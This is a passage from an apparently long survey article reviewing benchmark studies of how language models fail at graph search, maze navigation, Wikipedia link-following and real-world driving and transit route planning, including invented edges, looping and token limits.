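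Error rates varied widely among the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on more than 10% of the solvable problems when they were worded mathematically and more than 20% when they were worded in terms of friends. o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, made two errors in 5,000 attempts. Nearly all the models that made many errors made the same kind of error, declaring a solvable problem impossible.

Invented edges explain many of these answers, because each extra edge adds a restriction and can make a solvable problem unsolvable. In the mathematical wording, R1 wrongly answered "impossible" 39 times, and in 33 of those cases its reasoning included invented edges that would have made the problem impossible. The same was true of 15 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16 wrong "impossible" answers in the wording about friends, but of only 17 of 143 for Grok 3 Mini at low effort in the mathematical wording. Most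 of Grok's errors must therefore have had other causes or come from invented edges that didn't appear in its visible reasoning.

A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test that did not depend on reading it. They had noticed that the models mostly invented edges between the last nodes in the list, such as nodes 6 and 7 or George and Heather. They generated 400 dense, solvable graphs, and then another 400 that lacked the edge between 6 and 7 and would become unsolvable if it were added. For almost every model and wording, errors were least common on the original graphs, more common on the dense ones, and most common on those designed to exploit this mistake. This suggests that the invented edges affected the models' answers as well as their explanations.

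In both studies, models wrongly concluded that a problem had no solution, but they made opposite mistakes. In DeepRD they overlooked an edge, which cut off the only path, and in graph coloring they added an edge, which ruled out the last valid coloring. Heyman and Zylberberg did not look for overlooked edges, which are harder to detect in a text. They infer that these were rarer than added edges, because an overlooked edge would tend to produce an invalid coloring and the models seldom gave one. The studies' edge lists also differed greatly in length, and finding one edge among 23 is much easier than finding it among several hundred, so long lists may make overlooked edges more common.

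In many responses, the models invented an edge but still reached the right conclusion, sometimes because they corrected the mistake before finishing.

### The dispute over token limits

A model can fail on a long problem because it reaches its output limit. Earlier in 2025, Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles and found that the models failed on the harder versions. In some of these puzzles, the number of moves needed grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Lawsen argued in a reply that the models had reached their output limits, so their failures were not evidence about their reasoning.

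DeepRD is less open to this objection, because its routes grow only in proportion to the lookahead. Rameshkumar and colleagues also checked why each response ended and found that R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their length limits. Their token counts rose with lookahead up to a point and then fell. A manual check found no sign that the prompts had been cut off, since the reasoning mentioned edges from the very beginning of the list. The models also succeeded on long chains when the edges were in order, so the length of the answer was not the obstacle. The service occasionally rejected a request as too large, mostly at a lookahead of 800 with 16 branches, but these cases did not count as errors.

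A hard limit on output therefore does not explain the collapse of R1 and o3-mini. It may explain part of the chat models' results, because GPT-4o and V3 reached their limits at many lookaheads.

The decline in token use may also mean that the models stopped early when they could have continued, either because they missed an edge and treated the search as finished or because their training had favored shorter answers. The 20 false "no path" answers fit the first explanation, since R1 had missed an edge in nearly all of them. Prompting a model to keep checking might help if it stops too soon, but a model that cannot find an edge in a long list would need a different way to look it up.

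### Graphs of up to 160 nodes

*Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) introduced GrAlgoBench, which tested reasoning models on graphs from real networks instead of artificial ones. Its 2,700 graphs are pieces of networks such as the streets of London, Sydney, Dublin and Rome, the world's airline routes, and the links between Wikipedia articles. They have 8 to 160 nodes, and those in the largest group average 139 nodes and 408 edges.

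The answer to each of the nine tasks is a count, a sum, a length or a single node, not a route, and a program can check it immediately. Several tasks still require the model to trace paths. In one, based on London's streets, the model counts the nodes within a given number of steps of a starting point. In another, it gives the length of the longest shortest path in the graph, and in a third, it looks for the airport with the fewest other airports within a given distance.

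Most models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly once the graphs had more than 120 nodes. The results below are for the open model GPT-OSS-20B on all nine tasks and on the three "exploration" tasks, which require the model to follow many paths. A question counts as answered correctly if the answer the model gave most often over several attempts was correct.

| Nodes in the graph | All tasks | Exploration tasks |
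|---|---|---|
| 31 to 50 | 49% | 50% |
| 51 to 80 | 38% | 40% |
| 81 to 120 | 28% | 18% |
| 121 to 160 | 14% | 10% |

Stronger models did better, at least on medium-sized graphs. Qwen3-235B in its reasoning mode scored 96% on the exploration tasks with 31 to 50 nodes and 89% on those with 51 to 80. Reasoning made a large difference. On the exploration tasks with 51 to 80 nodes, Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without reasoning, scored 51% with it and 16% without.

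Part of the decline may come from the length of the text. Accuracy also fell when Zhang and colleagues kept the graphs the same but gave increasingly long descriptions of them. Their error analysis points to mistakes in carrying out single steps, poor memory for the graph, and redundant reasoning. The models used much of their reasoning to check their own work, but most of these checks did not improve the answer. This makes it seem less likely that a reasoning model will catch its own invalid edges. It might still do so, because a finished route can be checked against the prompt edge by edge, and these tasks gave the models no partial results they could check that way.

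These counting scores could be lower than the share of valid routes the same models would produce on the same graphs. A model has to find every node within six steps of the start to count them correctly, but it needs only the edges along a single route to give a valid one. But a model can also get the right count by luck, or through two errors that cancel out.

### Searching a network described in a long document

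In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) tested newer models on much longer prompts. The network consists of scientific papers, linked when one cites another. Every paper on the main path dates from April 2026 or later, so the models are unlikely to have learned the links in training. The prompt gives each paper's title, authors and list of references, mixed with unrelated text such as Wikipedia passages or program code, up to 200,000 tokens in most tests. A route can follow a link in either direction. Going from a paper to one of its references takes a single lookup, but finding the papers that cite it requires searching all the reference lists.

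The model has to say whether one paper is connected to another through a series of citations, choose which of four papers is connected to a given one, or count all the papers that can be reached. It does not have to give a route in these tests either. The networks are made up of separate trees of 100 to 250 papers each, and only one path joins any two papers in the same tree. False branches at least as long as the true path lead away from both ends of the true path. Depth is the number of papers on the path, including the first and last.

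Accuracy over all three kinds of question fell with depth for every model.

| Model | Depth 4 | Depth 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83% to 87% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested (75% at depth 8) | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and three Qwen3.5 models | 63% to 66% | 34% to 42% |

The decline began at greater depths for some models than for others. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed above 80% up to a depth of 16, while GPT-5.6 Luna and the Qwen3.5 models had already dropped to 39–48% at a depth of 8.

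The averages combine very different results on different tasks. Luna and the Qwen3.5 models answered no counting questions correctly. Those made up about a third of all the questions, so these models could score at most about 67% overall. Their scores of 63% to 66% at a depth of 4 mean that they got nearly all the other questions right. At depths of 16 and 32, both GPT-5.6 models and the Qwen3.5 models answered "no" to almost every yes-or-no question, which earned them about half of the points, the same as guessing.

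Network size mattered most for counting. As each part grew from 100 to 250 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy on the counting questions fell from 79% to 25%, and that of the other three models that could do the task at all fell to 5% or less. Depth made no consistent difference on these questions, because the model has to find every paper in the part whether the longest path is short or long. On the other two tasks, greater depth lowered accuracy more than greater size did.

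A further experiment suggests that the weaker models gave up the search too early. In the original multiple-choice questions, one of the four papers was always connected. Luna chose it 68% of the time and the smallest Qwen3.5 model 72%. Tran and Saparov then added a fifth option, that none of the papers could be reached, which was never correct. The two models chose it more than 80% of the time, so Luna's score dropped to 14% and Qwen's to 15%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Both models also wrote about half as much as before. Gemini 3.8 Flash was unaffected and scored 97%.

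This resembles R1's false "no path" answers on DeepRD, but the cause may be different. R1 had usually overlooked an edge during a long search. Luna and Qwen usually found the right paper when they had to name one, so their main problem with the fifth option was accepting a negative answer without searching enough. In route planning, a model's claim that no route exists therefore deserves less trust than a route it gives. A route can be checked edge by edge, while confirming that none exists requires a complete search.

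More reasoning effort helped only one of the three models for which Tran and Saparov compared settings. Luna improved from 38% at low effort to 48% at high effort, but wrote eight times as many tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71%, 75% and 66% at low, medium and high effort, and the smallest Qwen3.5 model stayed at about 40%. GPT-5.6 Sol was not part of this comparison, so its results at greater effort could be better than those in the table. Each setting had at most 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

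The amount of unrelated text had little effect on accuracy. When the prompt grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, but with so few questions the drop was not statistically significant. Longer descriptions did lower accuracy in GrAlgoBench, where the added words described the graph itself, so the model could not skip them.

These models are newer than R1 and o3-mini but failed at much shorter path lengths than those two did on DeepRD. A path of 32 papers has only 31 links. The prompt's form is a likely reason, because it spreads the network over a long document and the model must search for half of the information about each link. DeepRD's results support this explanation, since R1 and o3 began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64 when the network appeared as sentences instead of pairs of numbers. That is close to the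 range in which the GraphNIAH scores declined.

### Scores on Graphwalks

OpenAI has its own test of this kind, called Graphwalks. The prompt contains a long list of edges. In the main task, the model does a breadth-first search and returns the nodes at a given depth. In an easier task, called Parents, it returns the nodes with an edge leading to a given node, which requires searching the list but not following a chain of steps.

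The answer is a set of nodes, and the usual score, F1, gives partial credit. It combines precision $P$, the share of the nodes in the answer that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the correct nodes that appear in the answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the correct set has ten nodes and the model returns ten, eight of them correct, both shares are 0.8 and so is the score. A model could therefore average 80% without getting any set entirely right. A high score shows that a model can explore most of a large network, the main thing it needs to do to find a route. But it doesn't measure the share of valid routes, because a route is invalid if even one edge is wrong.

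Scores on lists of up to 128,000 tokens rose quickly. AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, reports 77.3% for o3 and 78.3% for GPT-5, both from 2025, and 93% for GPT-5.4, from March 2026. GPT-5.2 ranks first in LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS <128k* ranking, with 94%. The developers themselves reported all the results in that ranking.

Longer lists remained harder. In LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview leads with 80%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 61.5% and GPT-5.5 with 45.4%. This category covers a wide range of lengths, so a single score may not show a large decline as the lists get longer. Anthropic's later results are split by length. According to Agentpedia's summary of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on breadth-first search at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored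 85.9 and 68.1. The Mythos 5 scores are averages of five trials at maximum reasoning effort, according to jc-aiwiki.

At one million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the Parents task, 18 points more than on breadth-first search. It could therefore find nearly all the edges to one node in a very long list. Most of the points it lost on breadth-first search came from having to use the results of one lookup to start the next.

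The developers have since turned to other tests of long prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 each list only one, a programming test called ProgramBench. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results on MRCR, which requires a model to pick the right one of several similar passages in a long text. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to one million tokens, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If models overlook edges mainly because they have trouble finding items in long lists, this improvement should also help them plan routes, but MRCR does not test whether a model can link hundreds of such lookups without a mistake.

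## Tests in which the model moves one step at a time

In some tests the model chooses one move at a time instead of writing out a whole route. A program carries out each move and reports the result before the model chooses again. The setting can be a maze, a game map or a set of linked web pages. Inventing a connection that doesn't exist does little harm here. If the model tries to walk through a wall, the program rejects the move, and the model stays where it is and uses up one move. But the model may never reach its destination, because nothing stops it from revisiting the same places until its moves run out.

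*GraphWalk* (2026) compares step-by-step movement with one-shot answers on 10×10 mazes in which half the cells are walls and the solution takes at least 15 steps. Models that received the whole maze and answered at once often jumped between cells that don't touch or went through walls. Models that moved step by step, with tools that listed the neighbouring cells and their straight-line distance from the goal, found valid paths.

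Feedback that a move is blocked helps only if the model uses it. In a 9×9 maze in *VisGym* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 received a message at step 9 that a wall blocked the way left, and another at step 10 that a wall blocked the way up. By step 18 it had tried both directions three more times each.

### When going back is necessary

Suppose a model without a map enters a side passage three cells long and finds a dead end. It has to walk back out. If it later enters the same passage again, it wastes six moves on a loop but may still reach the goal. If it keeps going in and out until its moves run out, it is stuck in the loop and never reaches the goal.

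In a maze with only one route between any two cells, there is a limit to how much backtracking an explorer can need. An explorer that remembers which passages it has tried walks each one at most twice, once in each direction. An $n \times n$ maze of this kind has $n^2 - 1$ passages, so $2(n^2 - 1)$ moves are always enough. The explorer also never needs to be in the same cell more than four times, once on arrival and once after each of up to three failed branches.

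### Game maps in 2024

*GameTraversalBenchmark* (Nasir, James and Togelius, 2024), an early benchmark, falls between planning a whole route and choosing single moves. It used 150 game maps, most with three to eight objectives to reach in order. The model saw the map and wrote a list of moves to the next objective. A program carried out the whole list, and the model continued from wherever it had ended up.

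The model lost one point for each move and for each faulty output, such as an unknown action or a syntax error. It gained 200 points for finishing exactly on the objective and 100 for finishing one tile away, and lost 100 for finishing eight or more tiles away. Scores were then rescaled so that the best possible score was 100. GPT-4-Turbo scored 45 but reached only 19% of the objectives exactly. Random move lists of about the right length scored 18 and reached 1%, so the score gives considerable credit for ending up nearby. In a single run, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 scored 68 and reached half of the objectives.

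The benchmark reports the total number of moves and a path length that excludes immediate reversals, such as up and then down. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 81.0 moves and a path length of 80.9 per map, so it almost never stepped straight back. Both figures include longer loops, but neither distinguishes them from detours. Llama 3 70B averaged 267 moves per map and reached 1% of the objectives, and it could have been looping or taking detours.

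### Mazes up to 15×15

Einarsson tested eight models on mazes from 5×5 to 15×15. There were five mazes of each size, and each maze had exactly one solution path. Einarsson stopped testing a model at the first size where it failed all five mazes. The models attempted the same mazes with instructions in English and in Icelandic. The table gives the largest size at which each model solved at least one maze.

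| Model | English | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15×15 (largest in the test) | 15×15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12×12 | 8×8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11×11 | 8×8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11×11 | 8×8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8×8 | 8×8 |
| GPT-4o | 8×8 | 8×8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8×8 | 7×7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | none | none |

Most models became unreliable well before these limits, and their success rates dropped sharply on mazes larger than 7×7. The exception was o3, which solved every maze in the main test. In extra runs, it also solved a 30×30 maze but failed a 40×40 one. Performance dropped in Icelandic even though the layouts and coordinates were identical, so maze size was not the only obstacle.

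Every failed run ended because the model had visited one cell ten times, and none used up its allowance of $3n^2$ moves. No explorer needs more than four visits to a cell in such a maze, so these runs had gone far beyond necessary backtracking. But the 100% figure partly reflects the stopping rule, because a model that steps back and forth between two cells reaches ten visits in about 20 moves, while the allowance in a 12×12 maze is 432. Some of these runs might have escaped if they had continued.

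Einarsson also found that Claude Opus 4's average backtracking count, across successful and failed runs, rose from 6.8 in 5×5 mazes to 68.6 in 12×12 mazes. Collisions with walls were rare even in failed runs, averaging 0.8. The models therefore used the distances to the walls correctly at each step, but did not use the record of where they had been as well.

### Loops in newer models

Stronger models still loop when the network is large and unfamiliar. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could travel from one Wikipedia page to another by choosing links. The prompt listed up to 50 links from the current page and every page visited so far, and a game ended after 30 steps. On the hard games, where the shortest route has seven or eight links, the best model, Gemini 3.1, succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 96% on easy games, where the shortest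 route has three or four links.

The paper counts a loop whenever a model visits any page more than once, even if it makes a single sensible return to a well-connected page. To show how serious the loops were, it also reports how often models won after looping. Gemini 3 looped in 13% of easy games and won 62% of those, so many of these loops wasted steps but didn't prevent a win. It looped in 86% of hard games and won 10% of those, but it won every hard game in which it didn't loop. Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92% of hard games. The paper gives its win rate after looping as 1% in one place and 12% in another, but only 12% is compatible with its overall success rate of 18%.

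Models that looped more often won less often. This is partly because a game won in eight steps leaves fewer chances to repeat a page than one that runs to 30 steps. The number of times a model returns to the same page is better evidence that it is going in circles. In hard games, GPT-5 Nano visited its most frequent page 7.1 times on average.

Some models no longer get stuck when the explored parts of the map stay visible. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026) tested models on three grids of 19×21 cells. Each move revealed everything within two cells of the model's position, and the prompt showed all the cells revealed so far. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B reached the goal in every attempt on all three grids. On the second grid, the other seven models never reached the goal unless the prompt included worked examples,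 while random moves reached it in 3% of attempts.

Sandfuchs and colleagues describe "death loops" that lasted from tens of moves to more than 100, but they did not count revisits. They measured efficiency by the number of moves in successful attempts. Without examples, GPT-5 averaged 48 moves on the second grid, where the shortest route takes 25. Some of the excess was unavoidable because the model could not see the obstacles in advance.

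Weaker models got stuck even on a much smaller grid. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran three open models on 1,400 maps of 5×5 cells, with a limit of 24 moves. The prompt included a record of every cell the model had seen. They counted a loop when a run contained the pattern A–B–A–B. This excludes a single trip into a dead end and back, but it also misses longer circuits.

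| Model | Reached the goal | Runs with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 58.1% | 41.6% |

### Why models go round in circles

One possible cause of looping is that the model picks whichever move brings it closest to the goal. Suppose the goal lies to the east behind a wall, and the way around begins three cells to the west. A model that steps west moves farther from the goal. If it then picks the move that brings it closer, it steps back east, meets the wall, and starts again. Gemini 3 did something similar while looking for the Wikipedia page of Rojhuwas, an Indian village. From step 8 to step 30, it went mostly back and forth between the pages for Bawal and Rewari, the subdistrict and district that contain the village. Each looked like the closest page to the target.

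This example fits the explanation but does not test it, and greedy movement toward the goal cannot explain all loops. Sandfuchs and colleagues found that weaker models tended to move up and right, and often got stuck in corners with walls on those two sides. The tendency was strongest when the task was to uncover the whole map and there was no goal to reach. They used only three fixed layouts, so they could not show whether rotating the maps would have moved the loops.

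Another explanation for loops is that the model lacks a record of what it has done. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DeLoop*, using agents that call software tools instead of walking through mazes. They count a loop when an agent repeats a call and gets the same result. They took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B and sampled the next action with and without the record of the latest call. The model repeated that call 3.3% of the time with the record and 48.8% without it.

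This result also counts against the idea that models loop because they copy text already in the prompt. If copying were the main cause, removing the record should have reduced repetition, but repetition rose about fifteenfold. However, the experiment removed the record of only one call, and a long run of identical moves might lead to more copying than a single move does. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gives agents histories in which they have already repeated an action several times and checks whether they choose a different one. To isolate copying, such a test would also need matching histories without the repetition.

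Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs even with its full history, so a missing record can't be the whole explanation either. Luo and colleagues investigated whether models fail to work out which move is better or work it out but don't act on it. They trained a probe, a simple statistical model that reads information from another model's internal activations. The probe ranked the four possible moves by the remaining distance to the goal on the part of the map seen so far. In 34% to 58% of positions, the probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%.

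A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations during runs to favor the move the probe preferred. On 100 new maps, the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 14% to 30%, and its loop rate fell from 85% to 64%. The success rates of the two other models rose by 6 and 9 percentage points. The control program also replaced any suggested move into a known obstacle with the best legal move, which may account for part of the gain. Even so, the results support the view that some loops occur even though the model has the information it needs to avoid them.

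Models differ in how often their written reasoning mentions their past moves. In tests on partly visible mazes, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends, and that its reasoning almost never mentioned its past moves. Neither more reasoning effort nor adding its earlier reasoning to the history helped. In nearly all the looping Wikipedia games that Ziomek and colleagues read, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that they had already visited the page, but they often kept alternating between the same pages.

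### Lists, maps and other memory aids

MazeEval and the Wikipedia test both gave the model a list of the places it had visited, and loops were still the usual failure. Neither test compared runs with and without the list, so they do not show how much it helped. *LMAct* (2024) compared prompts with and without the model's past actions in a grid world. Including the actions almost always raised the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and the o1 models, but these scores measure overall performance, not loops.

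The form of the record also matters. In *MNIST-PRO*, Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026) had models identify handwritten digits in a hidden picture by moving a small window over it. The picture has no walls or dead ends, so models rarely need to return to a position. They measured the share of moves that ended at a position already visited, including moves that pushed against the edge of the picture. In one condition, the model could see all its earlier views. In the others, it saw only the current view and relied on its own notes, with or without coordinates. The table gives the results for pictures with two digits.

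| Model | All earlier views | Notes only | Notes with coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 12.6% | 19.7% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.2% | 25.4% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.3% | 45.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.3% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 49.3% | 71.6% | 46.1% |

Coordinates reduced revisits for nine of the ten models, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro. Longer runs offer more chances to revisit a position, so the rates are not fully comparable. But in the two conditions with notes, Gemini 3.7 Flash saw about the same share of the digits (61% and 62%) and needed 34 moves without coordinates and 19 with them, so most of the extra moves were wasted. Its accuracy also rose from 6% to 28% with coordinates, while GPT-5.6 Terra identified no pair of digits correctly with or without them.

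Sandfuchs and colleagues report that longer histories caused models to loop, though they give no figures. They therefore showed models only the current map and the one before it. Each map already included everything the model had seen so far, so older maps added little information and gave the model more text to search.

None of these studies compared runs with and without an instruction to backtrack. Chen and colleagues came closest, by prompting agents to reflect when they got stuck. With histories shortened to summaries, 57.3% of runs contained a loop, and prompting for reflection reduced this only to 55.3%. Loops were about as common when the summaries kept a list of past actions, at 52.0% to 62.7% of runs. When a program blocked repeated calls, the model still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks.

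Training worked much better. Chen and colleagues took runs in which the model had looped before trying a different action, and trained it to prefer that action at the point where it had looped. This lowered Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1% and its average number of steps from 15.0 to 4.7. Its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%, so most of the benefit for this model was that it failed sooner. The same method raised the larger Qwen3-32B's success rate more, from 37.7% to 44.8%, and lowered its loop rate from 38.5% to 12.9%.

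## Tests and incidents in real places when the model has no map

People who ask a chatbot for directions across a real city usually give it only a start and a destination. The model has to recall the streets or transit lines from its training text, which mentions some connections far more often than others. It also gets no feedback along the way, unlike in a maze test, where a program rejects a step into a wall. A driver following the directions discovers any errors on the road.

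### Driving and walking directions in 2024

In early 2024, Volkswagen presented a car with ChatGPT built into its voice assistant, and several other carmakers announced similar plans. Chen, Su and colleagues tested whether language models were ready to give directions in cars in *Can LLMs plan paths in the real world?* (2024). They asked GPT-4, Gemini and the small open model Mistral 7B for six routes starting at George Mason University in Virginia. Three were drives with turn-by-turn directions, to a baseball stadium in Washington, a paintball center about 30 miles away and a state park almost 300 miles away. The other three were walks on and around the campus, for which the models had to describe landmarks for someone who cannot read road signs.

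The researchers compared the driving routes with routes from the navigation app Waze and walked the landmark routes on campus. They counted an error as major if it could leave the traveller lost, and as minor if the traveller could probably recover by reading signs or asking someone. Major errors on the drives were gaps between roads that the model treated as connected (invalid edges), turns in the opposite direction (such as I-95 South instead of I-95 North), and wrong or missed highway exits. In one gap, Gemini sent the driver from University Drive straight onto the highway VA-28, although the shortest route between them is 8.8 miles long.

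None of the nine driving routes was valid, because each had at least three major gaps. Across the routes, the researchers classified 38 major errors as gaps, 22 as wrong directions and 10 as wrong or missed exits. The table gives the number of major errors in each route and the miles needed to close its gaps.

| Drive (length in Waze) | GPT-4 | Gemini | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stadium (21 miles) | 8 errors, 10.4 miles | 9 errors, 16.2 miles | 4 errors, 3.4 miles |
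| Paintball center (30.2 miles) | 5 errors, 4.2 miles | 5 errors, 28 miles | 11 errors, 83.3 miles |
| State park (291.4 miles) | 8 errors, 22.3 miles | 12 errors, 162.3 miles | 10 errors, 278.9 miles |

Mistral gave a made-up address for the paintball center, in another town about 50 miles from the real address, so the gaps in its route add up to more than the length of the whole trip. All three routes to the state park ended more than a mile away from it.

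Seven of the nine routes had fewer turns than Waze's. GPT-4's route to the paintball center had 7 turns, and Waze's had 18. This suggests that the models had learned the main highways and left out the smaller roads that connect them, though a list of turns can't confirm what a model has learned.

The models did somewhat better on the walks. Gemini's answer for one walk was the only one of the study's 18 answers without a major error. The other walking directions included gaps that skipped three or more buildings, and landmarks that did not exist or did not look as described. They also included detours. For the shortest walk, which students usually make with two turns, the models gave directions with seven or eight turns.

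Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the models could plan routes in the real world and that larger models were not clearly better. All nine routes failed, which supports the first conclusion for drives of this kind, but the sample is too small to compare the models. Mistral made the fewest major errors on the drive to the stadium and the most on the drive to the paintball center. Each model gave only one route per destination, so another attempt might have reversed either result.

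The study also measured only what the models could recall. Gemini first answered one of the walking questions with a link to Google Maps. The researchers then asked for written directions, which Gemini produced without using Google Maps. A user who followed the link might have received a better route. The models did not warn in their answers that they were working without a map.

One remedy the researchers propose is a reality check, such as looking up the distance between the two places. This would have exposed the error in Gemini's route to the state park, which was 462 miles long instead of 291, but probably not the four major gaps in GPT-4's 271-mile route to the same park.

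### Transit routes in four Chinese cities

TransitLM, from May 2026, tests newer models on enough questions to give a failure rate. It covers 13,666 bus and subway lines and 120,845 stations and bus stops in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chengdu. Each question gives the city, the coordinates of the start and destination, and a request such as how to get to the south gate of a university. The model answers with the lines and stations to use, the distance, time and fare, and how to get to the first station and from the last one to the destination.

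The reference route for the university gate takes Beijing's subway Line 12 and then Line 4. A program checks a route like this by looking up each consecutive pair in the list of stations. Two stations on the same line pass if the line connects them. Where the rider changes trains, the list gives one station number for each line, and the city's table of transfers must contain that pair.

General-purpose models had an easier version of the task. They only had to name the stations where the traveller gets on and off each bus or train, which would be four stations for the university route. A typical route in the records behind the test has about 14 stops and 1.5 transfers, so these models had to name about five stations instead of 14. The program could then check only whether both ends of a ride were on a common line and whether the transfers existed, so a model could not fail by getting the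 stops in between wrong.

Even so, Guo and colleagues found that the six models gave connected routes for only 45.0% to 75.5% of 1,000 questions. Of the connected routes, 15.4% to 40.2% used exactly the lines and stations of the reference route. The paper reports this and its other scores as shares of the connected routes, which the table converts into approximate shares of all questions. "Near both places" means that the first and last stations were within 3 km of the start and destination for a traveller on foot, 5 km by bicycle or 10 km by taxi.

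| Model | Connected | Connected and near both places | Same as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 75.5% | 71% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.9% | 47% | 15% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 61.6% | 52% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-pro | 60.5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 24% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 45.0% | 29% | 9% |

The middle column comes closest to measuring full-path accuracy, but its limits are generous. Three kilometres is more than half an hour's walk, and a route with a taxi ride at each end can start and finish up to 10 km from the right places.

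The last column leaves out workable routes that differ from the reference. Guo and colleagues therefore took some of the connected routes that missed the reference and compared them with the alternatives a routing engine had suggested for the same trip. About a fifth of GPT-5.4-pro's routes in this comparison matched an alternative exactly. Including those that matched the reference, about 21% of all its answers were routes the engine had suggested. The other answers that were connected and near both places may also have been workable, but nobody has checked them by hand.

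The test does not detect loops. A route that revisits stations can count as identical to the reference route, because the program compares the sets of stations in the two routes and ignores order and repetition.

### Connected routes between the wrong places

In another version of the test, Guo and colleagues removed the request and all the place names, and gave the models only the coordinates of the start and destination. The connectivity rate of all six general-purpose models rose, even though this change should have made the task harder.

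| Model | Connected, full question | Connected, coordinates only | Connected and near both places, coordinates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 75.5% | 81.3% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.9% | 80.3% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4-pro | 60.5% | 78.9% | 11% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 61.6% | 73.7% | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 45.0% | 65.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 64.9% | 10% |

For every model except Gemini, most of the connected routes started or ended too far from the places in the question. Guo and colleagues say this happened because the models could not tell where the coordinates were and fell back on stations that come up often in their training text. A model given a place name can try to reach an obscure bus stop near the destination and may get the line wrong, while a model given only coordinates can name two famous subway stations on the same line and pass the check. Counting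 the stations that each model named would test this explanation, but the paper does not give a count.

Connectivity ignores where a route begins and ends, so a program that always proposed the same one-stop subway ride would score 100%. A model can also raise its score by choosing stations that are easy to connect. In this test, GPT-5.4-pro's connectivity rate rose by 18 percentage points, while the share of its routes that were connected and also began and ended near the right places fell from 37% to 11%.

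Gemini was the exception, as about 80% of its connected routes still began and ended near the right places. It could therefore relate coordinates to stations much better than the others. However, the share of its connected routes that matched the reference fell from 40.2% with the full question to 17.7% with coordinates alone. For the other five models, the share was less than 1%.

### Small models trained on route records

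Guo and colleagues also trained their own models on these four cities, starting from small Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Besides the millions of route searches, the training text contained about a million descriptions of stations and lines, which listed each line's stops in order. The paper calls this approach "map-free", but the model lacks a map only when it answers, since its training text contained the equivalent of one.

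The researchers added each station's number to the models' vocabulary as a single token. This made it impossible for the models to produce a station number that doesn't exist, which can happen when a model writes numbers digit by digit. A route could still join two real stations that have no connection.

The trained models took a harder test than the general-purpose ones, with 10,000 questions and answers that had to list every intermediate station. Their connectivity rates were 93.5% for the smallest model, 95.0% for the middle one and 97.0% for the largest. A version of the largest model fine-tuned on three tasks together reached 97.9%. The tasks were giving one route, giving a route that meets a stated preference, and giving three alternatives. About 97% of this model's answers were both connected and near the right places, compared with 71% for Gemini on the easier test. Its answers remained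 connected and near the right places when it was given only coordinates, so its high connectivity did not come from defaulting to famous stations.

The training records include about 12.9 million route searches from a single day in the four cities. If the model had answered all of them and 97.9% of its routes had been connected, about 270,000 would have been disconnected.

The failure rate was higher for trips from places where few people search for routes. The researchers divided the cities into 500-metre squares and ranked them by the number of searches that began there. For trips that began in the least-searched 5% of squares, 10.2% of the 4-billion-parameter model's routes were disconnected, instead of about 3%. The share of connected routes that were exact matches fell further, from 71.0% to 38.2%. General-purpose models may have a similar weakness in less familiar places, but this experiment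 did not include them.

Preferences such as taking the bus or making fewer transfers also made the task harder. The smallest model gave connected routes for 85.0% of those questions, and the model trained on all three tasks did so for 95.3%.

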